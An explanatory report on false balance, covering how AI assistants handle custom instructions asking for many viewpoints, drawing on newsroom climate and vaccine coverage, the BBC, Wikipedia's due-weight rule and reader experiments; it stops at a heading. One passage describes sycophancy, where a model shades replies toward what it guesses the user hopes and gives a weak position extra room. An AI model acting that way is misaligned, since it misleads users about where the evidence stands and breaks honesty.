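# Honoring user requests for many viewpoints when the evidence is lopsided

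## What does a request for many viewpoints ask for, and what is false balance?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude let users write custom instructions, which the assistant applies to every later conversation. Many of these concern tone or format, but some ask for more than one point of view. A user might write "Give me several viewpoints on every question and treat them fairly", and later ask whether childhood vaccines cause autism, whether rent control makes housing more affordable, and whether minimum wage rises reduce employment.

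The answer to the vaccine question is a firm no. Researchers in several countries have followed very large numbers of children and found no more autism among the vaccinated. The rent question is partly settled. Most studies find that rent control holds down rents for the tenants it covers, and most also find that landlords respond by offering fewer apartments, so the overall answer depends on whose housing you have in mind. The wage question is open. Labor economists have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether moderate rises reduce employment.

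Suppose the assistant answers all three with a paragraph for each side and no comment on which side is stronger. This would be tolerable for the question about wages but misleading for the one about vaccines. The vaccine answer would be false balance, which means presenting positions as more evenly supported by the evidence than they are. The term comes from criticism of reporters who gave equal time to both sides of questions that scientists had largely answered.

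### How the instruction reaches the model

When a user types a sentence into a settings page, the software stores it and sends it to the model with each question, without changing the model itself. *Set custom instructions*, a help page from the French AI company Mistral, describes the instructions as part of the context for every task, alongside the user's prompt and any attached files. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) presents a tool that checks whether models obey such instructions. The tool similarly puts the custom instruction in a system message (text that the model receives before the user's own words) at the start of each test conversation, followed by the first question. So the model receives the sentence about viewpoints and the question about autism together, and has to write one reply that suits both.

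According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the instruction also applies immediately to all chats, and users can save up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on plans such as Plus and Pro. Anthropic likewise describes its "Instructions for Claude" as applying to every conversation on an account.

This causes no trouble for most preferences. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), the post that introduced the feature, gave the example of a teacher who no longer has to repeat that the class is third-grade science. That fact holds whatever the teacher asks next. A request for several viewpoints suits some questions better than others. The user wrote it before asking any of them, quite possibly with politics in mind, but it also applies to questions about vaccines and the boiling point of water. OpenAI warned in the same post that ChatGPT might sometimes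 overlook instructions, "or apply them when not intended".

Following the newest message over a standing preference works when the two conflict. In the *Offscript* pilot study, GPT-5 Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, did this consistently. When a standing instruction told it to be concise and the tester asked for three paragraphs, it wrote three paragraphs. But a user who has asked for several viewpoints and then types "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" has not withdrawn that request, so the model still has to work out what the request means for this question.

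### Why people write one

Some users ask for many viewpoints in their custom instructions. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 128 custom instructions from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Claude. One tells the model to "provide varied viewpoints to offer a well-rounded understanding", especially on contentious topics. Another asks for debates among a panel of experts. These instructions come from people keen enough to post their prompts publicly, and their reasons are less clear than their requests, so the motives below are partly inference.

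The most obvious reason to ask for many viewpoints is curiosity. Another is distrust of the model, and the collection has some signs of it: one user tells the assistant to challenge what the user says wherever it can find fault, and another asks it to "have interesting opinions (that don't have to be the same as mine)". Both users seem to expect flattery and to be trying to prevent it. Someone preparing for a debate wants the strongest version of the opposing case, even if that case is weak. And some people would rather have the material to decide for themselves than be given a verdict.

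On the vaccine question, these motives call for different responses. A curious reader may want to know how the belief in a link arose and why it lasted. A debater wants the arguments a vaccine skeptic will use, with replies to them. A parent deciding about a child's injections most needs to know where the evidence stands. A distrustful user is harder to help because they discount the model's verdict, so reasons they can check elsewhere will do more good than a confident tone. A distorted picture of the evidence would probably serve none of these motives.

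Clark and colleagues describe the user's trade-off using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's distinction between two risks in any inquiry, error (believing something false) and ignorance (failing to learn something true). They assign each user a number *r* between 0 and 1. At 0 the user wants as little false information as possible, and at 1 as much coverage as possible. A user who asks for several viewpoints is roughly asking for a higher *r*, accepting some wrong claims in order to miss fewer right ones. That seems worthwhile on the wage question, since any of several answers might turn out to be correct. On the vaccine question, a rival answer adds almost nothing but error unless the assistant marks it as wrong, since readers who see a false claim together with its refutation won't necessarily believe it.

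### Evidence, experts and the public

Lopsided evidence is evidence that strongly favors one answer to a factual question, whatever the public thinks. Expert consensus is the share of qualified researchers, or of relevant studies, that supports a claim. People often confuse these with each other and with public opinion, and the word "viewpoints" adds to the confusion because a viewpoint is something a person holds. The example questions used throughout this report give different results on each measure.

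| Question | Evidence | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | Strongly against | Close to unanimous | A minority believes in a link, and others are unsure |
| Does rent control make housing more affordable? | Fairly clear on covered rents and on supply, less so on who gains overall | Most economists skeptical | Split |
| Do minimum wage rises cost jobs? | Mixed, and sensitive to the size of the rise and the method of study | Divided | Rises are usually popular |

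An assistant that gave each view space in proportion to its popularity would make the vaccine question look unsettled. It might also make the wage question look more settled than it is, because a policy can be popular while economists still disagree about its effects.

The gap between the evidence and expert opinion is usually narrower. Most people cannot read several hundred studies, so they rely on expert consensus instead, and they are mostly right to. But consensus can lag behind the evidence. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium in the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stress and acid, and the profession took years to change its view. Consensus also depends on who counts as an expert. Economists and tenant lawyers both know a good deal about rent control, but polls of the two groups would give different results. Counting studies has a different weakness,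 because it gives a careless study as much weight as a careful one.

So "in proportion to support" is a less definite standard than it sounds. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-revised public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, asked for attention in proportion to each position's "level of acceptance and evidential support". For vaccines, these two measures agree if acceptance means acceptance among researchers, but diverge if it means acceptance among the public.

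Too much neutrality can mislead on any of these measures. Clark and colleagues warn that language models may default to a neutrality that misstates how perspectives are distributed. They argue that a model can interpret its sources, while an encyclopedia mainly aggregates them, and that the model should help users see how strong each position is and how much support it has.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

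Everything so far applies to factual questions, which evidence could in principle answer. Evidence alone cannot answer value questions, which are about what is good, fair or worthwhile. False balance in the strict sense is an error about facts, so if two people agree on every effect of rent control but disagree about whether a city should adopt it, an even-handed account of their disagreement does not misrepresent the facts.

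The difficulty is that people rarely ask one kind of question at a time. The rent question is factual in its grammar, but "affordable" conceals a choice. Split up, it becomes something like this:

- Does rent control lower rents in the apartments it covers? (Mostly yes.)
- Does it shrink the supply of rental housing? (Mostly yes.)
- Should a city protect the tenants it has at some cost to people who would like to move there? (A value question.)

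Presenting several viewpoints as equals would be false balance for the first two, but an honest answer to the last includes several viewpoints. An assistant that treats the whole question as a matter of opinion hides what the studies found, while one that treats it as settled makes an unstated judgment about whose interests count.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends that the model separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides", to avoid false equivalences. This is good advice, but it does not remove every judgment, because values also affect which facts seem worth mentioning. A summary of rent control that covers only new construction and one that covers only evictions can both be accurate and still lead readers toward opposite views of the policy.

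The other two questions are also closely related to value questions. Reasonable people disagree about whether a government should require vaccination, which is partly a question of liberty. That disagreement doesn't support the claim that vaccines cause autism, although an assistant looking for a second viewpoint might use it that way. Similarly, a person can accept that a minimum wage rise will eliminate some jobs and still favor it.

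### What the instruction settles and what it leaves open

The user asks for more than one view but doesn't specify how much space each should get, or whether the reply should state which has the best support. "Treat them fairly" doesn't answer either question. It could mean giving each side the same number of words and no verdict, or it could mean applying the same standards to each side and reporting how each one fared. A judge who hears both parties under the same rules can rule for one without being unfair to the other.

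A reply about vaccines can present the belief in a link, explain where it came from, set out the arguments for it, and state plainly that the evidence is against it. Such a reply is accurate and contains several viewpoints, so the instruction as written does not conflict with accuracy. The conflict arises when the assistant fills both gaps in the instruction in the way that takes the least thought, reading "several" as "equal" and "fairly" as "without a verdict". This reading does little damage on the wage question, but it misleads more as the evidence becomes more lopsided.

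Word count is only a rough guide to false balance. A reply might spend most of its length on the weaker position without any false balance, because explaining a mistaken claim well enough to show what is wrong with it can take longer than stating the correct one. Even a very short reply can mislead. "Some researchers see a link between vaccines and autism, while others disagree" may be literally true, since a few people with research credentials do hold the view, but it leaves the reader with a badly wrong idea of the field.

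Sycophancy, or shading an answer toward what the user seems to want to hear, makes a model more likely to adopt the careless reading. When a user asks for several viewpoints on vaccines and autism, a model trained partly on human approval may take the request as a sign that the user hopes the link is real. It might then give the weak position extra room or leave out the sentence that would disappoint the user. Including a second view because the user asked for one is just following instructions, but it becomes sycophancy when the guess about the user's hopes changes what the reply presents as true.

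An assistant can also fail in the opposite direction, by ignoring the instruction. Asked about vaccines, it says only that they do not cause autism, or mentions the other view just to dismiss it. The answer is accurate, but it gives a debater no material, and a curious reader never learns about the 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield that set off the scare, or that the journal later retracted it. A user who suspected the model of bias now has an example to point to. Ignoring the instruction does more harm on the wage question, because presenting only one side of a real dispute also misstates the evidence, making it look more lopsided than it is.

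Models sometimes disregard custom instructions. In the *Offscript* pilot, Clark and colleagues tested 65 instructions from Reddit, and an auditing model flagged conversations in which GPT-5 Chat seemed to have broken them. Two human annotators agreed that 22.2 percent of the flagged conversations were real violations, and at least one thought so for 48.1 percent. The violations described in the paper mostly concern length and format, so these figures don't measure how often models ignore requests for many viewpoints. They do show that two experts often disagreed about whether the model had followed an instruction, and "treat them fairly" leaves much more room for disagreement than a length limit does.

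## What did newsrooms and Wikipedia learn about giving both sides space?

Reporters faced this problem long before software developers did. They learn early to call someone on each side of a dispute and give both about the same attention. There are sensible reasons for this habit, but each can produce false balance when the dispute is about a scientific finding.

Fairness is the obvious reason to give both sides space. In a dispute over a school budget, the two camps want different things, and it isn't the reporter's job to choose between them. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, cite the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who considered equal weight a basic check on bias in political stories but argued that in science it makes claims look equally well supported when they are not.

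Balance is also quick, because a reporter can call one person on each side in an afternoon, which is too little time to read the research. But this method always gives each side one voice, whether researchers are split evenly or ninety-nine to one.

Balance also spares the reporter from judging the science. The communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, whom the Boykoffs quote, called it "a surrogate for validity checks", because the typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to test a claim. Readers then have to test the claim themselves, though most have less time and expertise than the journalist.

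Finally, balance protects reporters, who can answer an accusation of bias by pointing to the quotation from the other side. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman called such routines a "strategic ritual" in 1972. Outsiders can exploit this predictable habit. The Boykoffs describe a draft plan, leaked in 1998, by oil companies, conservative policy groups and trade associations. The group wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations, and measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The plan could work even if reporters didn't believe those scientists, as long as they kept quoting both sides.

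### Climate coverage, 1988 to 2019

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff produced the best-known count of false balance. They searched four leading US newspapers (the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*) for "global warming", found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002, and read a random sample of 636. They could classify how 340 of these treated the human contribution to warming. Just over half of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming.

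Coverage also became more evenly divided while scientists were becoming more confident. In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasized the human role. Balanced stories became dominant in 1990, the year of the first report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The Boykoffs attributed this shift to politics and to a small group of skeptics who had become regular sources.

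The Boykoffs also sorted 367 stories by how they covered what to do about warming, and found that 78.2 percent balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, since scientific bodies had called for mandatory action. This part of the study is much weaker. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that the Boykoffs had found a real problem in how reporters described the science, but objected that they had confused it with the question of what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because whether to impose emission cuts is partly a question of values. An earlier Inkstain post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), pointed to polls in which the US public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate, which seems at odds with the idea that balanced stories had misled the public. Experiments on readers would be needed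 to settle whether they had, because a count of articles doesn't measure what readers came to believe.

Maxwell Boykoff later repeated the analysis for 2003 to 2006. US papers still diverged from the science in the first two years and less so afterwards, while the British papers in the sample did not diverge significantly. The largest recount, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly, Boykoff and colleagues, 2021), sampled 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 2,662 dealt with the causes of climate change.

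| Treatment of the human contribution | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 (340 articles) | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Human causes only | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Human causes emphasized | 35.3% | 90.0% |
| Roughly equal treatment | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Human causes doubted or dismissed | 6.2% | 4.2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the newer sample covers more countries and includes letters and editorials, which are not expected to be balanced. But the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* appear in both studies, and in the newer one only 6.9 and 3.9 percent of their articles, respectively, fell into the equal-treatment row, so the change is surely real. McAllister and colleagues concluded that it was time to retire blanket statements about balanced climate coverage. They noted that other researchers had still cited the 2004 paper more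 than 800 times since 2016, often as evidence of a current problem.

The remaining errors were concentrated in a few conservative papers, where outright dismissal of the human role in climate change was often more common than false balance. In Canada's *National Post*, 20 percent of relevant articles dismissed that role and 9 percent treated the two views as equals. The *Daily Mail* and its Sunday edition had a similar split.

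Much of the press moved away from balance but kept quoting skeptics. Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser, cited by McAllister and colleagues, found reporters moving toward a more interpretive style, in which they still quoted contrarians but in a context that dismissed what they said. The Boykoffs had also judged that the stories in the second row of the table, which presented both sides but emphasized the human role, matched the science most closely.

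An article can also leave readers uninformed without any false balance. McAllister and colleagues set aside 2,194 articles, almost half their sample, as not applicable. Some barely touched on climate, but others were about climate change and never mentioned what causes it. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Climate scientists say news coverage ignores cause of UK heatwave* that scientists now object that stories about extreme heat leave out the link to greenhouse gas emissions.

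### Vaccines and autism

Christopher Clarke, then at Cornell University, studied how leading British and American newspapers covered the supposed link between vaccines and autism from 1998 to 2006, after Andrew Wakefield's paper. In his summary of the project, *Questions of Accuracy and Balance* (2008), he set out to check health officials' charge that the press had given supporters of a link too much prominence.

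The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) quotes the main figures from an article by the journalist Curtis Brainard. Clarke classified 60 percent of the British articles and 49 percent of the American ones as "balanced". But he counted articles that mentioned neither position as well as those that mentioned both, so these shares overstate how often reporters set the two against each other. Among the one-sided articles, British ones more often favored a link between vaccines and autism, while American ones more often rejected it. About 41 percent of the American stories included some attempt at rebuttal.

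False balance was only part of the problem, at least in Britain, where much of the coverage took the wrong side. Brainard's article in the Columbia Journalism Review quotes the physician Ben Goldacre, who argued that the original research had never justified the media's interpretation of it, and that there would have been no scare if reporters had paid attention at the start. Balancing the quotations better later on would not have fixed that. Brainard also reports evidence that fear of a link, fed by press coverage, led some parents to delay or refuse vaccines, although more than 90 percent of children in both countries still received the recommended ones.

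### What the BBC changed

The BBC has a formal duty of impartiality, so it could not leave each reporter to decide how much space to give each side. In 2010 its governing body at the time, the BBC Trust, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to examine its science coverage. In his report, the main part of the Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), Jones judged the output accurate and generally excellent. His main worry was an "over-rigid" use of the impartiality guidelines. He caricatured it with a mathematician who discovers that 2 + 2 = 4, an activist who insists on 5, and a presenter who concludes that the answer is something like 4.5 but the debate goes on.

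His real examples are more useful, because they show that airtime is only one of the ways to lift a weak position:

- In June 2010 the *Today* radio programme followed a report on genetically modified potatoes with a campaigner from Friends of the Earth, who made a series of inaccurate statements. Neither the scientist nor the reporter was in the studio to answer.
- A phone-in on herbal medicine had one expert present, an advocate of the practice. A scientist had explained the dangers on air the day before, when many of the phone-in's listeners were probably not tuned in.
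- When an inquiry upheld the honesty of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, *Newsnight* let a prominent climate change denier speak first, last and longest.

Jones wanted the BBC to keep including opponents, but to choose ones who knew the subject. On the potatoes, he suggested scientists worried about genes crossing between species, or economists who disagree about the effect on poor farmers.

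The BBC accepted Jones's recommendations with one change, agreeing to a science editor for its news division and promising training on impartiality in science. According to Ponsford (2014), in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*, Jones complained three years later that BBC News was still making the same mistakes. In August 2017, the *Today* programme interviewed Lord Lawson, a former finance minister who chaired a climate-skeptic lobby group, and he made false claims about the climate. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, found the following April that the programme had broken its rules because the BBC had not challenged him sufficiently.

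That September the BBC sent its journalists a four-page guide, parts of which appear in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018). The BBC admitted that it got climate coverage "wrong too often" and told staff that they did not need a denier to balance a debate, just as a football report does not need someone to deny Saturday's score. But it did not exclude any opinion entirely. Skeptics could still discuss how fast warming will proceed or what governments should do, and even an outright denier might sometimes appear if the interviewer was knowledgeable. Journalists had to tell the audience whom a guest represented and whether the guest had scientific authority.

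All this is compatible with "due impartiality", the standard British broadcasters must meet. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2024) defines impartiality as not favoring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Ofcom adds that the standard does not require equal time for every view, or an alternative viewpoint in every news story. In July 2026 it proposed similar rules for the BBC's website, apps and social media accounts. Ofcom's draft *BBC Online Material Code* (2026) would require the BBC to include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" on major controversies, give them due weight and avoid misrepresenting views or facts.

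Ofcom defines a matter of controversy as one that politicians, industry or the media are debating. The definition leaves out researchers, so a politician can make a settled finding count as controversial by disputing it. Editors then have to rely on the word "due" in "due impartiality" to keep the finding from looking unsettled, and Ofcom leaves the details to their judgment.

### Wikipedia's rule

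Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief to make that judgment, so its volunteers wrote a more explicit rule. Their neutrality policy requires an article to represent every significant view published in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors call this due weight. They may not weigh a view by its popularity with the public or among themselves.

The rule sorts views into three groups, following a test that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed in 2003. If most experts hold a view, an editor should be able to support it from standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent adherents, and the article should describe the view and attribute it to them. If only a tiny minority holds it, the view stays out, even if the editor is convinced it is true, except perhaps in an article about the view itself. Editors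 may cover a fringe theory at length in its own article, provided they also explain how experts have received it. For example, the article on the Earth does not discuss modern flat-Earth belief, but a separate article describes that belief in detail and makes clear that it is wrong.

Under a related rule, editors state uncontested facts plainly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. "Some scientists believe that vaccines do not cause autism" would break this rule because it presents a finding as an opinion.

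The policy leads to a different kind of answer for each of the three questions from the previous section. On minimum wages, there are several camps with prominent members, and each deserves a proper account. On rent control, the finding that landlords supply fewer apartments gets most of the space, followed by named dissenters. A general article on vaccines need hardly mention autism, but the question of whether vaccines cause autism should be treated like an article about that claim, with a full description of it and the reasons it failed.

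The rule's strength is that two editors who disagree about a subject can still agree on what the sources contain. But they first have to agree on which sources are reliable, and they argue about this constantly. Because the policy forbids editors from relying on their own research, an article will also repeat an expert error until the experts correct it. Under this rule, an article on ulcers in the early 1980s would have given only a short paragraph to the bacterium that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed as a cause.

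### When the editors are wrong

Critics of this approach have a serious point, because someone has to decide that a debate is over, and that person usually works among people who already think so. John Bridcut, who wrote an earlier BBC report on impartiality, reminded Jones that the BBC had once considered its reporting of the 1926 General Strike impartial, which no historian would now accept. The BBC's guidelines warned against treating "consensus or received wisdom as fact". Bridcut thought the BBC should not close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though it need not give them equal time. Ceri Thomas, the editor of *Today*, added that if an orthodoxy is right, its supporters should be able to answer its critics.

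Thomas's argument depends on the better case winning on air. But the BBC's environment analyst told Jones that politicians and paid pundits had proved much better speakers than the scientists they faced. Bridcut's argument is harder to answer because nobody has a clear rule for when to stop listening to articulate opponents of a finding, who can keep arguing after any reasonable doubt about it is gone.

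Excluding a view can also reduce trust. Some people told Jones that a special exemption for science would let opponents of vaccines or climate research claim that the BBC had declared itself closed to criticism. They thought this risk outweighed the benefits of an exemption, and he tended to agree. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* called the Boykoffs' argument a case for censorship. The institute had an interest in the matter, since Boykoff and Boykoff name it as an industry lobby group, but readers who already distrust the press may well see the argument the same way.

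Coverage of Iraq before the 2003 invasion is the hardest test for due weight. The US and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, and leading newspapers featured these claims prominently. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. In May 2004 the editors of the *New York Times* admitted that alarming articles had tended to be displayed prominently, while later ones that cast doubt on them were sometimes buried. The *Washington Post* found that it had run more than 140 front-page stories focused heavily on the administration's case and had put much of the skeptical reporting on inside pages. Reporters at the Knight Ridder newspaper group, who talked to lower-ranking officials, did better.

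An editor could have defended all of this as due weight, because presidents, prime ministers and intelligence chiefs were on one side and the dissenters looked marginal. But a mechanical rule of giving both sides equal space would have served readers better.

Due weight should follow evidence rather than official opinion. By that standard, the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program was weak even before the war. Specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived program. Agreement among intelligence agencies was weaker evidence than it seemed, because some of them relied on the same informants.

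This only partly solves the problem, though. United Nations inspectors had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but they also reported that Iraq had not accounted for its old ones, and many independent experts expected some to turn up. The fair summary in March 2003 was that the claim was unproven, and an editor who followed the evidence could have printed that. But nobody outside the agencies could examine the intelligence itself. Climate and vaccine scientists, by contrast, publish their data and methods, and rivals in other countries can make a career by overturning their findings. Agreement deserves far more weight when people can check each other's work than when they have all seen the same secret file.

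### What carries over to an assistant

A good deal of this transfers. An assistant can give views room in proportion to their support, keep disputes about policy apart from disputes about findings, and tell the user who holds a view and with what expertise. The Lawson ruling and the herbal medicine phone-in both suggest that a correction belongs right beside the claim it corrects. The Iraq coverage is a warning about sources, since a model that has read a thousand articles repeating one official statement has still seen only one piece of evidence. (How well a model can tell the difference is a separate problem.)

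The reporter's excuses apply less well to an assistant. It has no afternoon deadline and knows at least some of the research on most questions, so it has less reason to quote two sides instead of checking who is right. The wish for protection still applies, because a company with customers across the political spectrum has good reason to fear accusations of bias. An assistant also writes both sides itself instead of interviewing a live guest, so it can choose the best-informed version of a weak position and answer it in the next sentence.

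The largest difference is that this user asked for both sides and can ask again, whereas a newspaper editor chose them for a mass audience, most of whom would never look any further. Wikipedia's treatment of views held by tiny minorities is therefore a poor model for the assistant's reply. Leaving the claim that vaccines cause autism out of a general article on vaccines is sensible editing, but leaving it out here would ignore the user's instruction. The request justifies including more views, but it doesn't justify making any of them look stronger than they are.

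## How does two-sided presentation change what readers believe?

Researchers test how two-sided articles affect readers by randomly assigning people different versions of a text, then asking them what they believe. Most of the experiments below measure perceived consensus, the share of experts a reader thinks support a claim. Some also measure the reader's own opinion or intentions, which usually change less.

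### Two comments beside a full count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether one comment from each side could mislead people even when they had a complete count of expert opinion. In his first experiments, participants saw how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews of each of ten films, with the titles removed, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics had largely agreed that five of the films were good, and had been lukewarm or divided about the other five. One group saw only the counts, while another also read an excerpt from each film's best review and one from its worst, labeled as such.

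The excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the good films from the mediocre ones. Koehler ran the experiment three times, with about 200 to 300 people in each, and the two groups differed by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest difference came when participants had to rate each excerpt first and so could not skip it. In that version the average estimate for a good film was 84 with the excerpts and 89 without them, while estimates for the mediocre films hardly differed.

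He then used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants read one statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists nearly all agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93 percent thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and only 2 percent disagreed. The panel split on the other two, including the claim that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt the job prospects of people with few skills (38 percent agreed and 36 percent disagreed). About half the participants also read a comment from an economist on each side.

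When nearly all the economists agreed on an issue, people who read the comments perceived much less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough of it to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on issues that divided the economists, such as the minimum wage.

Koehler measured perceived agreement in three ways: a general rating of how much the experts agreed, the chance that two randomly chosen panelists would share an opinion, and the number of 20 further experts who would agree with the statement. Participants could work out good answers to the last two from the table. On the carbon tax, the chance of a match is about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87 percent, and about 19 of 20 new experts should agree. The comments made settled and divided issues seem more alike, most clearly in the general rating. The effect was not statistically significant on the question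 about 20 experts. Perhaps people could still read a number off the table even as their overall impression changed, and that impression is probably what most readers remember.

Koehler didn't test why the comments swayed readers who had also seen the count, but he suggested several causes. People are bad at allowing for how someone chose an example. In a 1980 experiment, participants who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew that he was unusual. Similarly, readers may know that a comment comes from one of the few dissenters and still give it too much weight. Two opposing comments also suggest two camps, which may pull estimates toward an even split. Or seeing a conflict may make readers feel unsure, and they then assume that the experts are unsure too. Koehler thought it less likely that the comments just distracted readers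 from the numbers, because pairs of middling reviews that did not conflict had a weaker effect.

After the last film experiment, Koehler's participants rated how much the critics had agreed with one another across all ten films. The average was 2.53 for people who had read opposing excerpts and 3.63 for people who had seen only the counts, a far larger gap than in the film scores. This result matters especially for custom instructions, because a user who gets a matched pair of views in every reply might likewise conclude that experts rarely agree about anything. The problem would not be visible in any single reply. The participants spent about five minutes on films they could not identify, so applying the result to months of use is a guess.

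### Vaccines and climate change

Vaccines arouse stronger feelings than films or carbon taxes. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke, whose newspaper count appears in the previous section, ran two experiments on the supposed link between vaccines and autism. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), 320 undergraduates each read one of four articles: one with claims for and against a link, one with only claims for it, one with only claims against it, or one unrelated to health. The balanced article left its readers less sure of vaccine safety and more inclined to believe that experts had doubts. Fewer of them also intended to have their future children vaccinated.

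Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, used a similar design with 327 participants and looked at how the doubt arose. Readers of the balanced article more often believed that medical experts were divided, and this belief statistically accounted for their lower certainty that vaccines do not cause autism. The analysis fits the idea that readers of a balanced article infer that experts disagree. But it can't prove which belief came first, because the researchers randomly assigned only the articles. Some readers may have begun to doubt the vaccine first and then assumed that experts shared their doubt.

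In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered perceived consensus, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it. It made no difference whether the contrarian had relevant expertise. The BBC's advice to tell audiences whether a guest has scientific authority is still sound, since people deserve to know who is speaking, but a label may not do much to reduce the speaker's influence.

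The effect varies across experiments. Koehler describes one by Corbett and Durfee in which a comment from a dissenting expert did not reliably change readers' sense of how certain the science was. In another, by Jensen and Hurley, reading two conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another. Overall, two-sided presentation seems to lower perceived consensus on settled questions, but usually by a modest amount.

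### How much a statement or a warning repairs

A weight-of-evidence statement is a sentence identifying the position that most of the evidence or most experts support. Sharon Dunwoody, the communication researcher who had described balance as a substitute for checking claims, recommended this remedy to journalists in 2005. They would still report both sides, but would also find out which side most experts supported and say so.

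In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) measured how much it helps to tell readers about the scientific consensus, and compared this with warning them about staged debates. They divided 714 Americans into five groups, four of which read a mock news article where climate scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and contrarian scientists rejected it. Before the article, some readers saw a statement that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, some saw an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate to confuse the public, and some saw both. Everyone then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming.

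| What people read | Average estimate of the consensus |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Two-sided article | 63.5% |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1% |
| Statement and warning, then article | 83.9% |

The article lowered readers' estimate of the consensus by 5.4 points. When the warning came first, the estimate was about the same as among people who read nothing. The statement raised the estimate by 22.6 points over the article alone, about four times the drop the article caused. Most of that gain corrected an existing underestimate, since people who read nothing put the consensus 28 points too low. Adding the warning to the statement brought no further gain.

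Here the statement came before the contrarian view, but it also works afterwards. Imundo and Rapp's readers saw it last, and it prevented the drop in perceived consensus and sometimes raised it. In Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the researchers recommend it as a way to protect a consensus while "allowing for fringe voices to be heard". Users who ask for several viewpoints want something close to this.

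Kohl, Dunwoody and colleagues reported in *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) that showing how expert opinion is divided between conflicting claims reduced some of the uncertainty those claims create. The wording probably matters. Koehler cites work by Kortenkamp and Basten suggesting that a vague label, such as calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees", does not fully remove the effect. He also cites a vaccine experiment by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues in which numbers did more to offset false balance when they appeared with a photograph of the scientists in the majority.

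These statements can succeed even though Koehler's participants were misled with exact numbers in view, because the studies used different comparison groups. Cook and colleagues compared people who read the statement and the article with people who had read nothing. Koehler compared people who saw the count and the comments with people who saw only the count. Cook and colleagues had no group that read only the statement, and such a group might have put the consensus well above 86 percent. Adding a statement to a two-sided text leaves people better informed than they were before. They may be slightly worse informed than if they had read the statement alone, but that small loss comes with asking to see both sides.

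Stating the consensus also works less well when the weaker side attacks the consensus itself. Cook and colleagues describe an experiment in which van der Linden and colleagues showed people a consensus message together with text from the Oregon Petition, which more than 31,000 people with science degrees had signed to deny that greenhouse gases are disrupting the climate. The petition cancelled the benefit of the message. People who also read why the petition was misleading did become more accepting of climate change. The explanation was that anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign, and more than 99 percent of the signatories had no expertise in climate.

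In their second experiment, Cook and colleagues showed the petition text to some of 392 Americans. Perceived consensus averaged 54.5 percent among people who saw neither the petition nor a warning, and 44.5 percent among those who read only the petition. It averaged 51.6 percent among those who first read a warning about an old cigarette advertisement that claimed the backing of thousands of physicians. These averages are noisy. The clearest effect was on strong supporters of free markets, whom the petition swayed most and the warning protected.

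### Answering the weaker side

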